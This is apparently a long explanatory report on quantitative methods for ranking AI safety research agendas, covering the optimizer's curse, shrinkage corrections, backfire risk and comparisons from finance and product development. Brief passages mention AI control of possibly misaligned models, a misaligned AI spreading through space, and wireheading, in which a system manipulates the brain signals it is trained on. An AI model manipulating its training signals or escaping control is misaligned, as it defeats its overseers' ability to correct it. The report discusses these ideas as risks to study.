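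MichaelDickens set the multiplier by intuition and thinks it may be too generous. When he fixes it at 1, the second ranking reverses, and general alignment becomes 1.5 times as good for animals. This is because the multiplier averages 4, and 2.7 ÷ 4 is about 0.67, or 1 ÷ 1.5. Someone who favours general alignment and someone who favours alignment-to-animals could therefore disagree only about whether early money attracts more money.

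The harm assigned to the bad outcome could matter even more. MichaelDickens assumes that a good future would help animals far more than a bad one would hurt them. He accepts that a reader could reasonably set the harm at 100 times his figure or more, if the bad future would spread wild animal suffering across the universe. With a 70 per cent chance of the good outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the bad one, solving general alignment would harm animals on average if the bad outcome did more than about 2.3 times as much harm as the good one did good.

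The model is less useful for choosing between technical agendas, because it treats all general alignment work as a single category. MichaelDickens says neglected sub-fields of alignment should get a multiplier too. A researcher starting a new sub-field could claim the same factor of 4, which would cancel the advantage that decides MichaelDickens's comparison. He also says the results matched his intuition, and that he may have subconsciously adjusted the inputs to get them.

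### Priorities that depend on aliens

A series of EA Forum posts from 2025 derives new priorities from the "Existence Neutrality Hypothesis", which holds that little would be lost if humanity never spread into space, because alien civilisations would use most of the same resources about as well. The posts estimate that aliens would take 84 per cent of the resources humanity would otherwise have used, and would create 90 per cent as much value from each unit. Multiplying these gives about 0.75, so only about a quarter of the value of humanity's civilisation would be lost.

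This makes preventing human extinction 75 per cent less valuable. It also gives a reason to do "Plan B" work, which tries to improve what happens if alignment fails. A misaligned AI that spread through space would take resources from aliens who might have used them well, so stopping its spread would be valuable even after humanity had lost control.

The posts calculate the marginal value of four targets. The figures below are based on a 50% chance that humanity achieves alignment and a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would spread into space.

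| Target | If aliens replace none of the value | If aliens replace 75% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Stop a misaligned AI from spreading | 0 | 0.12 |
| Make any civilisation that spreads from Earth more likely to be aligned | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Existing AI safety work, divided equally between preventing extinction and improving alignment | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Plan B's value is proportional to the share of humanity's value that aliens would replace, so it is worth nothing if they would replace none. With these inputs, it overtakes preventing extinction only when that share is above about 43 per cent. The 84 per cent estimate also depends on evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for as well as what it would cause. If a researcher rejects that theory, or doubts that aliens are common enough to take the resources, this model gives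 them no reason to switch to Plan B.

Even if the premise is right, improving the odds of alignment still ranks highest in the table. The posts also suggest that AI control could lose value. Control monitors and restricts models that may be misaligned, and it could lose value because it guards against early AI systems, some of which might be able to kill everyone but be too weak to survive afterwards and spread. The posts describe such changes as speculative and say it is unlikely that any agenda would turn out to be harmful.

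The model also assumes that a given amount of effort has the same effect on every target, except that probabilities close to 0 or 1 are harder to change. But agendas differ in how much a year of work achieves, and the posts don't estimate how much control, interpretability or any other agenda would shift the probabilities. They rank the outcomes that research might aim for, so a researcher would still have to work out which agenda best serves each outcome.

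### Other recent attempts

Published models that compare technical agendas are hard to find. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a September 2025 post on the EA Forum, was a request for estimates of how much a donation to each organisation would reduce the risk of extinction. MichaelDickens replied that there was no such evaluator. He wrote that nobody could match GiveWell's rigour and that rough estimates would rest on made-up inputs that readers would dispute, but he still thought people should make more of them. Replies in the thread mentioned some 2021 models by Nuño Sempere and an analysis of AI safety YouTubers by Marcus Abramovitch and a colleague at the funding platform Manifund.

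In *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*, Lydia Nottingham (2025) asked whether Manifund could publish rigorous evaluations of safety organisations. She had spent about 20 hours on the question and expected that she would have written something quite different after 100.

Little of the newer quantitative work uses expected value to rank research agendas. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how an AI company should divide its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The model treats safety research as a single quantity, so it can help a company decide how much computing power to give safety research but not which agenda to support. *AI Security Priorities* and the survey by O'Brien and colleagues compare research areas by averaging experts' ratings, not by calculating expected value.

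A survey could produce relevance weights by asking each expert how many hours of work on one agenda they would trade for an hour on another. The answers would still be judgements, but they would come from many people with different views, and their spread would show how much the experts disagreed.

### Finding the assumption that matters

The models are most useful for showing which disagreements affect a decision. Suppose a researcher can start work on agenda A immediately. Agenda B would take two years of retraining, and she would then be 80 per cent as productive as on A. Over five years, with CAIS's 20 per cent discount, the two options are worth

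agenda A: 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 = 3.36 years

agenda B: 0.8 × (0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41) = 1.25 years.

She should choose B only if an hour on it is worth more than 2.7 hours on A, or about 2.1 hours (5 ÷ 2.4) without the discount. If she thinks B is ten times as relevant, she doesn't need to settle the discount rate, because B is the better choice with or without it. Her choice depends on the rate if she thinks B is only 2.5 times as relevant.

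*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends a similar exercise for models of how AI causes harm. Modelers would find the input whose uncertainty affects the result most, then run experiments to reduce that uncertainty. It also argues that numbers make a model easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts that AI will multiply some kind of damage tenfold, and consistent yearly records show no increase, the model is probably mistaken. In reply to the question about an AI safety GiveWell, one person suggested making each estimate conditional on a particular worldview, so that people who disagree about fundamentals could each find the estimate that applied to them.

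Nobody appears to have published a check of any of these agenda comparisons against outcomes. MichaelDickens used another model to estimate the value of AnimalHarmBench, a test of how AI models treat animal welfare, and someone familiar with the project replied that it had cost about $30,000, roughly a tenth of what he had assumed. This was a partial check, and costs are the easiest inputs to correct in this way. CAIS recommends comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group, which could show whether 2 per cent of their work moved to a new topic, but not whether power aversion deserves a weight of 100.

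## Why do expected-value estimates mislead, and what corrects them?

An analyst who chooses the research agenda with the highest estimated value from among several will usually get less value than estimated. This happens even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning their errors average zero, because an agenda is more likely to rank first if its value was overestimated. Smith and Winkler named this effect and proposed a correction in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

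### How far the top estimate overshoots

Suppose several agendas are equally good, and an analyst estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for how far the highest estimate exceeds the true value on average.

| Agendas compared | Overestimate, in standard deviations of the error |
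|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

If one standard deviation of error is a factor of ten, the top estimate is typically about 14 times too high with five agendas and 35 times too high with ten. With the 70 or so agendas in the *Shallow review*, it would be more than 200 times too high.

The optimizer's curse doesn't depend on the normal distribution. If we choose the option with the highest estimate, its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. The chosen option is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best option. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's overestimate averages zero, so the chosen option's overestimate averages at least zero.

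The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values differ. If three options are one standard deviation apart, the top estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations, and the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. Smith and Winkler corrected their figures in 2007, after a consultant noticed an error in their simulation. They had first reported an overestimate of 0.22 standard deviations.

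Shared errors also weaken the curse. Suppose two equally good agendas each have an even chance of an estimate that is too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the analyst will choose one that is. If both errors always go the same way, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time. An error in the probability of AI catastrophe moves every agenda's estimate in the same direction, so it doesn't favour any of them, whereas an error in one agenda's relevance weight favours some agendas over others.

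The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that someone subject to the curse may still be making good decisions while expecting too much from them. That is true if all the estimates are equally reliable, since the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. But a speculative agenda has a wider range of possible errors than a well-studied one, so it is more likely to rank first by luck.

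### Shrinking an estimate

Smith and Winkler's correction combines each estimate with a prior, which describes what the analyst would expect before making the estimate. If the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions on a logarithmic scale, the analyst keeps only a fraction of the distance between the estimate and the typical value:

fraction kept = (spread of true values)² ÷ [(spread of true values)² + (spread of errors)²]

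Suppose the values of agendas vary by 0.5 orders of magnitude, so that about two-thirds of them are within a factor of three of the typical agenda, and that estimates err by 1 order of magnitude. The correction then keeps 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 0.2 of an estimate's distance from the typical value, measured in orders of magnitude. An estimate of 100 times the typical value, which is two orders of magnitude above it, shrinks to 0.4 orders above, or about 2.5 times the typical value. These figures are medians, and comparing averages instead gives a ratio of about 2.2.

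Now suppose a second agenda has an estimate of only ten times the typical value, but people have studied it well enough for the error to be 0.25 orders of magnitude. The fraction kept is 0.8, so the corrected value is about 6.3 times the typical one. That is well above the first agenda's corrected value, even though the second agenda's original estimate was only a tenth as large.

The result depends heavily on the prior. The table shows what happens to the first estimate if the analyst changes only the assumed spread of true values.

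| Spread of true values, in orders of magnitude | What "100 times the typical value" becomes |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 40 times |

Nobody has measured how widely agendas vary. The microdooms post assumes a 19-fold gap between high and low performers, which corresponds to a spread of about 0.5 orders of magnitude, but that figure describes people rather than agendas. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) called the solution "rather straightforward", but readers objected that it wasn't obvious which prior to use.

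*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, develops this objection. A good prior needs records of past estimates and of what those projects achieved, and such records rarely exist for novel causes. The analyst describes first putting the chance of a future technology at 1 in 10,000, then at 1 in 100, and settling on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. Using guesses like these in Bayes' rule makes them look like measurements.

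But an analyst who skips the correction is still using a prior. Taking "100 times" at face value means assuming that agendas vary without limit, which is harder to defend than any row of the table. A rough correction is useful mainly for comparing estimates of different quality, not for getting an exact figure for any one of them.

### Karnofsky against literal estimates

The classic argument for such corrections among donors is GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by co-founder Holden Karnofsky. He compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more, though ranking by average puts the first higher. He mentions a beer-rating site that corrects for this by adding ten imaginary reviews, all at the site's average score, to each beer.

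The same method changes the order of two research areas in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. Three experts rated the importance of predicting new abilities at 5.00 on average, and nine rated overseeing AI agents at 4.67. If the average area scored 4, adding ten imaginary ratings of 4 to each would lower the first average to 4.23 and the second to 4.32, putting overseeing AI agents ahead.

Karnofsky was criticising people who decide where to give using only a formula with many guesses or very rough estimates in it. One of his examples is the argument that reducing extinction risk must be the best cause because the stakes are so large that any imaginable chance of success is enough. People who rely on such formulas sometimes add what looks like a generous discount, such as a 99.99 per cent chance that they are completely wrong. Karnofsky replies that the discount should grow with the claim.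 Suppose past experience suggests that an action's value is usually within 1 unit of zero. Someone claims a value of X, but the estimate is so rough that its error is also about X. The corrected value is

X ÷ (X² + 1)

which is about 0.1 if X is 10 and 0.001 if X is 1,000. With the fixed discount, the value would be 0.0001 × X, which a large enough claim can make as high as anyone likes.

The formula works this way only because the error grows with the claim and the normal distribution makes extreme values almost impossible. Toby Ord, a philosopher who replied under the post, agreed that raw estimates need adjusting but rejected normal and lognormal priors for cases like these. Even in global health, he wrote, some programmes do harm, and others save so much money that their cost-effectiveness has no upper limit. If very good options are more common than a normal curve implies, a high estimate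 should shrink less.

Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post and is now chief executive of Anthropic, argued that maximising expected value could be the right goal, but that writing down probabilities and multiplying them was the wrong method. He compared that method to explaining the Second World War by simulating elementary particles. Another commenter, Jonah S., replied that the best causes might be many orders of magnitude better than the rest, and that people relying on intuition often miss such differences. Jonah S. thought detailed calculation would be especially useful for choosing between ways to prevent global catastrophes.

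Amodei disagreed. He argued that most extreme technologies were poorly understood and relatively far off, so the main question was whether anyone could do anything about them yet. Asking this is sensible before building a model, but in 2011 it would have led people away from AI safety when the field had very few researchers and, if returns are logarithmic, each extra person would have added the most value.

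### Many arguments instead of one

Karnofsky described an alternative in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person makes a best guess at each step of a single model and accepts the answer. In cluster thinking, the person considers the decision from several perspectives and limits the influence of the more uncertain perspectives, however extreme their conclusions.

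His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that researches space settlement. A sequence thinker discounts the space charity's estimated value by 95 per cent for speculative calculations, 75 per cent for doubts about the organisation, 80 per cent for expert opinion and 95 per cent for the poorer record of such charities. The discounts together cut the estimate 8,000-fold, but the space charity still wins because the initial figure was so large. A cluster thinker counts that result as one uncertain point in the space charity's favour, and prefers the vaccine charity for its stronger expert support, track record and organisational quality.

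A cluster thinker gives a shaky claim that one cause is 100,000 times better no more weight than a shaky claim that it is ten times better. The Bayesian correction has a similar effect, so this is less arbitrary than it seems. If the analyst keeps a fifth of the estimate's distance from the typical value, measured in orders of magnitude, as in the first example, an estimate of 100,000 times the typical value shrinks to ten times.

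The formula also shows why independent estimates help. If four of them put an agenda at 100 times the typical value, their average has a quarter of the error variance of a single estimate, and the corrected value rises from 2.5 to 10 times the typical value. If half of each estimate's error variance comes from a shared source, such as the same optimistic view of future AI, the corrected value rises only to 3.7 times. Asking four people who read the same forum posts may therefore add little to asking one of them.

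But cluster thinking is hard to check. A person can add perspectives until their favoured agenda wins, and nobody else can see how much each one counted. It also holds back correct but unusual ideas, because Karnofsky counts conventional wisdom as a separate perspective. He accepts that sequence thinking is better for discussion and for finding new ideas. In his experience, sequence thinkers ask naive questions about unfamiliar subjects but eventually understand them more deeply, while cluster thinkers start with reasonable beliefs and improve less. If he is right, newcomers to AI safety should build models to learn about the field but not rely on one to choose an agenda.

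### Work that makes things worse

None of these corrections can turn a benefit into a loss when the analyst works in multiples of a typical value. But safety work might do harm, and several comments on Hazem's estimate of the value of a safety career discuss this. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the difficulty is "having the sign of your impact be positive". He thinks even worthless research does harm because it distracts people, and that researchers who exaggerate their progress encourage false hope.

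MichaelDickens believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. For example, training models on human feedback made them better behaved but also better products. He also suspects, with less confidence, that work on aligning current models crowds out long-term work that matters more for superintelligence.

False reassurance could do more damage than either. Suppose a company will release a system only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is below 1 per cent. Safety research lowers the real risk from 10 to 5 per cent, but lowers the company's estimate from 3 to 0.5 per cent. The company then releases a system it would otherwise have held back, and that system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Although the research made the system safer, it increased the overall danger, unless a rival would have released something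 just as risky anyway.

These harms are limited. Crowding out can't do more harm than the displaced work would have done good, and publishing a commercially useful method a month before a company would have found it speeds up AI by at most about a month. Yudkowsky gives no evidence that neutral work is rare, and an unread paper is unlikely to distract many people.

Hazem asked whether a model could include a 90 per cent chance that each doubling of safety staff cuts risk by 10 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it raises it by 10 per cent. The expected reduction would be 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 per cent, only a fifth lower than if safety work always helped. MichaelDickens was unsure about this approach and thought people shouldn't start a safety career until they could explain why past safety work had been harmful and how they would avoid doing the same.

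His advice is more useful than the adjustment for choosing an agenda, because agendas probably differ in their chance of doing harm. Suppose one agenda has a 5 per cent chance of doing harm and another has a 40 per cent chance, and each would otherwise do an equal amount of good. Their expected values are 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the full benefit. The first is worth 4.5 times as much, even if the two score the same on importance, tractability and neglectedness.

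AE Studio, a software company that looks for alignment ideas few others are pursuing, drew this criticism for its "neglected approaches" agenda. One critic said the company seemed to choose ideas by a version of ITN and argued that the score should also include the chance that progress would backfire. The critic was especially worried about training AI systems on signals from people's brains, because a system might learn to manipulate the signals instead of doing what people want, a failure that researchers call wireheading. The critic also had doubts about brain-computer interfaces and about applying neuroscience to interpretability. The critic recommended making many bets while limiting how much damage each could do.

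The critic didn't estimate how likely any of these failures was, so the argument gives AE Studio reason to examine the projects more closely before starting them, but not enough reason to drop them. It also shows a weakness in looking for neglected work, since an idea may be neglected because others consider it dangerous.

### No effect, benefit or harm

The *Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* builds in the possibility that a project does harm. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released it in 2023 to compare projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. The user enters a range for each input, and the program runs 150,000 simulations with values drawn from those ranges. In many runs a safety project changes nothing, because no catastrophe was coming or because the catastrophe happens anyway. In some runs the project prevents extinction, and in others it causes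 an extinction that would not have happened otherwise.

Mo Putera, another commenter on Hazem's post, gave the default settings for a small project on AI misalignment. There is a 96.4 per cent chance of no effect. If there is an effect, it has a 70 per cent chance of being good and a 30 per cent chance of being bad, and the harm is 30 per cent as large as the benefit would have been. So the project has about a 2.5 per cent chance of helping and a 1.1 per cent chance of doing harm. If the full benefit is 1, the expected value is

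0.0252 × 1 − 0.0108 × 0.3 ≈ 0.022.

The chance of harm lowers the estimate by only about an eighth, so someone who simply maximises expected value would still support the project.

Risk aversion can reverse that verdict. One standard approach starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Here the worst outcome is −0.3. The chance of avoiding harm is 98.9 per cent, or about 0.979 when squared, and the chance of success is 2.5 per cent, or about 0.0006 when squared. The project is then worth

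−0.3 + 0.979 × 0.3 + 0.0006 × 1 ≈ −0.006.

Squaring almost eliminates the weight of the small chance of success and roughly doubles the weight of the small chance of harm. Rethink Priorities has published estimates for AI misalignment work under several kinds of risk aversion, and nearly all are negative.

These verdicts apply to people who are cautious about the difference they personally make, but someone who is cautious about humanity's survival would reach the opposite conclusion. With the default settings, the project lowers the overall probability of extinction, which is better at any level of risk aversion if survival and extinction are the only two outcomes. A researcher who turns the project down therefore avoids the chance of being responsible for harm but leaves everyone else somewhat less safe.

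The model's default settings are guesses, and its results are unstable. When it includes a long future, its estimate for existential-risk work can change from positive to negative between one set of 150,000 simulations and the next. The estimate stabilizes only after billions of simulations, because most of the value comes from a few in which humanity spreads across space.

Rethink Priorities used a newer cross-cause model to launch a fund in May 2026. *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* (2026) says the model covers factors including risk attitudes, different ethical views and uncertainty about AI. The model divides money among funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, so it doesn't compare one safety agenda with another. A commenter on the announcement worried that half the research team had been strong advocates for animal welfare, while none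 seemed to have a special interest in global health.

### Inputs that move together

The 2023 model draws each input independently, and Rethink Priorities warns that links between inputs could reverse the results. For example, if projects are more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would spread fastest, existential-risk work could have a hugely negative expected value.

A simpler link, between the size of the risk and the progress research can make, affects most estimates of safety work. Suppose an analyst multiplies the size of the risk by the progress a year of research would make, and thinks each is equally likely to be 1 or 9. If the two are independent, the average product is 5 × 5 = 25. But one reason the risk might be high is that alignment is hard, and research makes less progress on a hard problem. If a risk of 9 always comes with progress of 1, and a risk of 1 with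 progress of 9, the product is always 9. Treating the inputs as independent here makes the work look almost three times as valuable as it is.

People can also unintentionally choose inputs that fit a conclusion. Analysts look for mistakes when an answer surprises them and tend to stop when it doesn't, so mistakes that support the expected answer survive. Small adjustments can add up to a large error, since raising each of four inputs by half makes their product about five times as large. MichaelDickens suspected he had done something similar in a model whose ranking reversed when he changed one multiplier.

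### Which repairs help

Replacing single figures with ranges shows how uncertain an estimate is, but can make the overestimate worse. In a typical model, a 90 per cent range of 1 to 100 has a median of 10 and an average of about 27. A less certain analyst might use a range of 0.1 to 1,000, which has the same median but an average of about 500. The project then looks 19 times as good only because the analyst is less sure about it. A range therefore also needs a prior, or at least an upper limit that the analyst can defend.

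Sensitivity tests, in which the analyst changes an input and recalculates, show which guesses matter. They miss links between inputs unless the analyst changes several together. They also can't reveal a consideration that the model leaves out, so a result that still looks good in the "pessimistic" case may be robust only to the doubts the analyst thought of. GiveWell gives the example of an argument for cryonics, the freezing of bodies for future revival, with ten steps, each with a probability of 50 to 80 per cent. If the list omits a condition with a 1 in 100,000 chance of holding, varying the other ten probabilities won't reveal the mistake.

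Outside review has the best record in these cases. A forecaster found Hazem's wrong risk figure about six weeks after the post appeared, and a consultant found the error in Smith and Winkler's simulation after publication. Reviewers are better at catching wrong facts than wrong judgements, because a judgement has no source to check. An analyst can get more from reviewers by asking them to estimate the main inputs before they see the result, so that the result can't influence their estimates.

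The last correction is to act only on large gaps between estimates. Hazem would let a comparison of careers decide only if one came out at least about five times better, and calls that figure a hunch. 80,000 Hours wants a hundredfold gap before it is reasonably confident. The right threshold depends on the size of the errors. The table again assumes that agendas vary by 0.5 orders of magnitude, and shows how often the agenda with the higher estimate is actually better.

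| Error in each estimate | Fivefold gap | Hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 59% | 74% |
| 0.5 orders | 76% | 98% |
| 0.25 orders | 96% | over 99% |

When estimates can be off by a factor of ten, choosing the agenda whose estimate is five times higher is only slightly better than tossing a coin. Hazem's rule makes more sense when the two estimates share their least certain inputs, such as the probability of catastrophe, because those errors cancel and the remaining ones may be fairly small. The rule doesn't protect against getting the sign of an effect wrong, or against four inputs that are all biased in the same direction.

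If the gap is smaller, a researcher can still choose the option with the higher estimate when everything else is equal. Usually something else differs, such as the mentor or how easily she could leave, and she should then decide based on those differences. If the option with the highest estimate is also the least certain, a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* suggests spending most of the remaining effort on trying to prove that estimate wrong. If the estimate holds up, its error is smaller and it needs less shrinking.

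## Do simple rules or detailed models choose better in other fields?

A direct test would have some researchers choose safety projects with a checklist and others with an expected-value model, and then compare what they achieved. None of the checklists and models described so far comes with such a test. The closest evidence comes from psychology, finance and company research, where people can compare predictions with grades, returns or sales, and from experiments on predicting which AI research ideas will work.

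### Equal weights against expert judgement

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tried to predict how well faculty members at the University of Oregon had rated 111 psychology graduate students. He used each student's test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college.

He used regression to find the weights that best fit the data for half the students, then tested those weights on new students. The predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Putting the three figures on a common scale and adding them gave a correlation of 0.48. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of only 0.19. If all these figures follow normal distributions, the committee would pick the better of two students 56 per cent of the time, and the simple sum 66 per cent.

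The committee's result is uncertain because Dawes could use its ratings for only 23 students. With that sample, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. The committee had also admitted all of these students, so its ratings of them probably varied little. But equal weights predicted better than judges in four other comparisons.

| Prediction | Judges | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
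|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Even formulas with random weights did at least as well as the judges on average in all five comparisons, as long as each weight had the right sign. Dawes concludes that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining the information. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features the same doctors had recorded did.

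Dawes suggests that regression needs at least 15 or 20 cases with known outcomes per factor before its weights beat equal ones. Regression beat equal weights in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 factors, or 78 patients per factor, but lost to them in the study of grades, which had only nine students per factor. Nobody can fit weights to the catastrophes that AI safety agendas have averted, so an analyst who weights the factors unequally has to guess the weights.

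*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined many studies of human health and behaviour. Formal methods were about 10 per cent more accurate than expert judgement on average, and substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

Both works favour scoring over intuition, but neither favours checklists over models. Regression is a model, and the formal methods in the meta-analysis include statistical ones. Sherburn's 11 questions are closer to intuition than to scoring, because researchers have to weigh the answers in their heads. An expected-value model combines its inputs by a fixed rule, but in AI safety most of those inputs are intuitive guesses.

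The exact weights in a score often matter little. If two criteria are unrelated, a score that counts one double has a correlation of 0.80 with a score that counts the other double. This may partly explain why adding the ratings in the 2025 expert survey, instead of multiplying them, left the same five areas at the top.

### When optimising makes things worse

Investors can use a model to decide how much to put into each asset. The standard model takes estimates of each asset's average return, its volatility and how closely it moves with the others, then calculates the mix with the best return for its risk. A much simpler rule is to divide the money equally among the assets.

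In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 models for optimising an investment portfolio with the simple rule of dividing money equally among the available assets. They used seven sets of market data and measured performance in periods after those used to estimate the models. None of the models was consistently better than equal division in return relative to risk, value to a cautious investor or the amount of trading required.

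An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), gives an example of how a small error can do this. Two assets each return 8 per cent a year with a volatility of 20 per cent, and they move almost exactly together, with a correlation of 0.99. The best mix is half of each. If the investor mistakenly estimates one return at 9 per cent, the model's recommended mix becomes 635 per cent of the money in that asset and a bet of 535 per cent against the other. This mix still returns 8 per cent, but its volatility is about 26 per cent instead of about 20.

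More data would help, but the model needs an impractical amount. DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that with 25 assets, it needs more than 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, before it can be expected to beat equal division. With 50 assets, it needs more than 6,000 months. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. Yuan and Zhou (2023) derive almost the same figures mathematically in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, assuming that equal division achieves 85 per cent of the best possible return for risk.

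Newer market data give a more mixed result. *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison with returns up to 2023. No strategy beat equal division on every dataset and measure, but more strategies beat it on some datasets than in the earlier comparison. The standard model's monthly return for risk was 0.42 on one dataset, compared with 0.19 for equal division, but only 0.06 on another, compared with 0.22. To benefit from the model, an investor would have had to know beforehand which kind of market they were in.

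Equal division can be optimal or close to it even when the data are good. Yuan and Zhou prove that it approaches the best possible result as the number of assets grows, if one common factor drives all the returns and the remaining risks average out. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) gives a more general result, that equal weights have the lowest risk if every item contributes equally to the combined error. In its tests on stock-market forecasts, optimised weights regained their advantage over longer periods.

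It can also help to trust the estimates only partly. Yuan and Zhou find that mixing equal weights with estimated ones beats equal division when there are few assets relative to the amount of data. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) discusses a proof that, as doubt about the inputs grows without limit, the portfolio with the best worst-case result approaches equal division. Moving toward equal weights resembles the correction for the optimizer's curse, which also moves unreliable estimates closer together.

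Hogarth, who studies judgement and decision-making, cites forecasting trends over time as another case where simple methods have beaten ones that are better in theory. He argues that many scientists reject such findings because the findings contradict their theories. But he chose his cases to illustrate that resistance, so they don't show how often simple methods do better.

### An agenda is not a share portfolio

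A researcher can't follow the equal-division rule. Someone who divided a working year equally among the 70 or so agendas in the *Shallow review* would have less than four days for each, too little to get anything done on most of them.

A researcher also can't make the mistake in the two-asset example, because nobody can do a negative amount of interpretability research. If the investor couldn't bet against an asset, the same error would lead them to put everything into one of two nearly identical assets, which would cost them almost nothing. Similarly, a researcher loses nothing by misjudging which of two equally good agendas is better. The serious mistake is choosing a much worse agenda after badly overestimating its value.

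Funders can divide their money, but equal division has a different purpose for them. Suppose a funder has ten agendas to choose from. Spending the whole budget on one of them would avert 100 microdooms, while spending it on any of the others would avert 1. If twice as much money always does twice as much good, equal division averts

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9 microdooms.

A model that picks the best agenda only 30 per cent of the time, and one of the others the rest of the time, does much better on average:

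0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 1 = 30.7 microdooms.

Equal division has the same expected value here as choosing an agenda at random, so any method that beats chance at finding the best agenda also beats equal division. Investors accept a lower average return for less risk, but a funder who wants to avert as many microdooms as possible has no such reason to divide the money equally. Diminishing returns would be a reason. DeMiguel and colleagues use equal division only as a benchmark that a more complicated method should have to beat, and don't recommend it even to investors.

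### How companies pick research projects

Companies that develop new products face a more similar choice, since they must pick projects before knowing which will work. *Portfolio management for new product development* (Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt, 2001) reports a survey of how North American firms choose projects. Financial methods, which estimate a project's future profits, were the most popular but produced the worst results overall. The best-performing firms relied more on scoring models and on strategic methods, which set aside money for different types of project according to the company's goals.

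Cooper and Edgett's *Portfolio Management* gives the share of firms using each method. A firm could use several methods but had at most one main method.

| Method | Firms using it | Firms using it as their main method |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 77.3% | 40.4% |
| Strategic | 64.8% | 26.6% |
| Charts, such as risk against reward | 40.6% | 8.3% |
| Scoring models | 37.9% | 18.3% |
| Checklists of yes-or-no questions | 17.5% | 2.7% |

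Only five or six of the 205 firms surveyed relied mainly on checklists, which is too few to show whether checklists work better than financial models. If the survey supports any simple method, it supports scoring.

Cooper and Edgett think the financial methods do badly because companies often lack reliable figures when they have to choose, not because of the methods themselves. Cooper and Sommer (2023), in *Dynamic Portfolio Management for New Product Development*, give the example of Procter & Gamble, whose forecasts of projects' value were on average less than half of the projects' actual value. An average error of this size needn't affect the company's choices, though, because an error shared by all the forecasts doesn't change how the projects rank.

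Cooper and Sommer still recommend financial estimates, but want companies to update them after each round of testing and use them alongside a scorecard. In their example, a company's first sales forecast may be little more than a salesperson's guess. After customers have tried several prototypes, the forecast is based on some evidence. An AI safety researcher could likewise re-estimate a project's chance of success after the first week of experiments.

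### Why the company surveys prove little

The firms in these surveys chose their own methods, so financial methods could be correlated with weak results without causing them. A company with poor projects may turn to strict financial controls because it is already in trouble, and a company in a mature market may rely on profit forecasts because it mostly makes small improvements.

Managers also rated their own firms' projects on six measures. Two of these were how well the projects and the spending fitted the company's strategy, which gave an advantage to firms that allocate money by strategy. The North American survey didn't cover what happened to the products after launch.

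*Project portfolio management for product innovation* (Killen, Hunt and Kleinschmidt, 2008) surveyed 60 Australian organisations. Using financial methods wasn't linked to having more valuable projects, but it was linked to doing worse at entering new product areas. This could matter for AI safety because past figures help least in new areas. But five methods and ten measures gave 50 possible correlations, and at the usual threshold two or three would look significant by chance.

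Organisations that rated their choice of projects higher on the six measures also reported that more of their launched products succeeded, with a correlation of 0.63. But the ratings had no significant link to revenue or profit from new products, so they are weak evidence that one method of choosing projects is better than another.

### Can anyone predict which research will work?

Checklists and models both help only if people can tell, at least roughly, which research will succeed. Recent experiments test this by having someone predict which of two AI research ideas with the same goal will score higher on a set of benchmarks (standard tests of performance).

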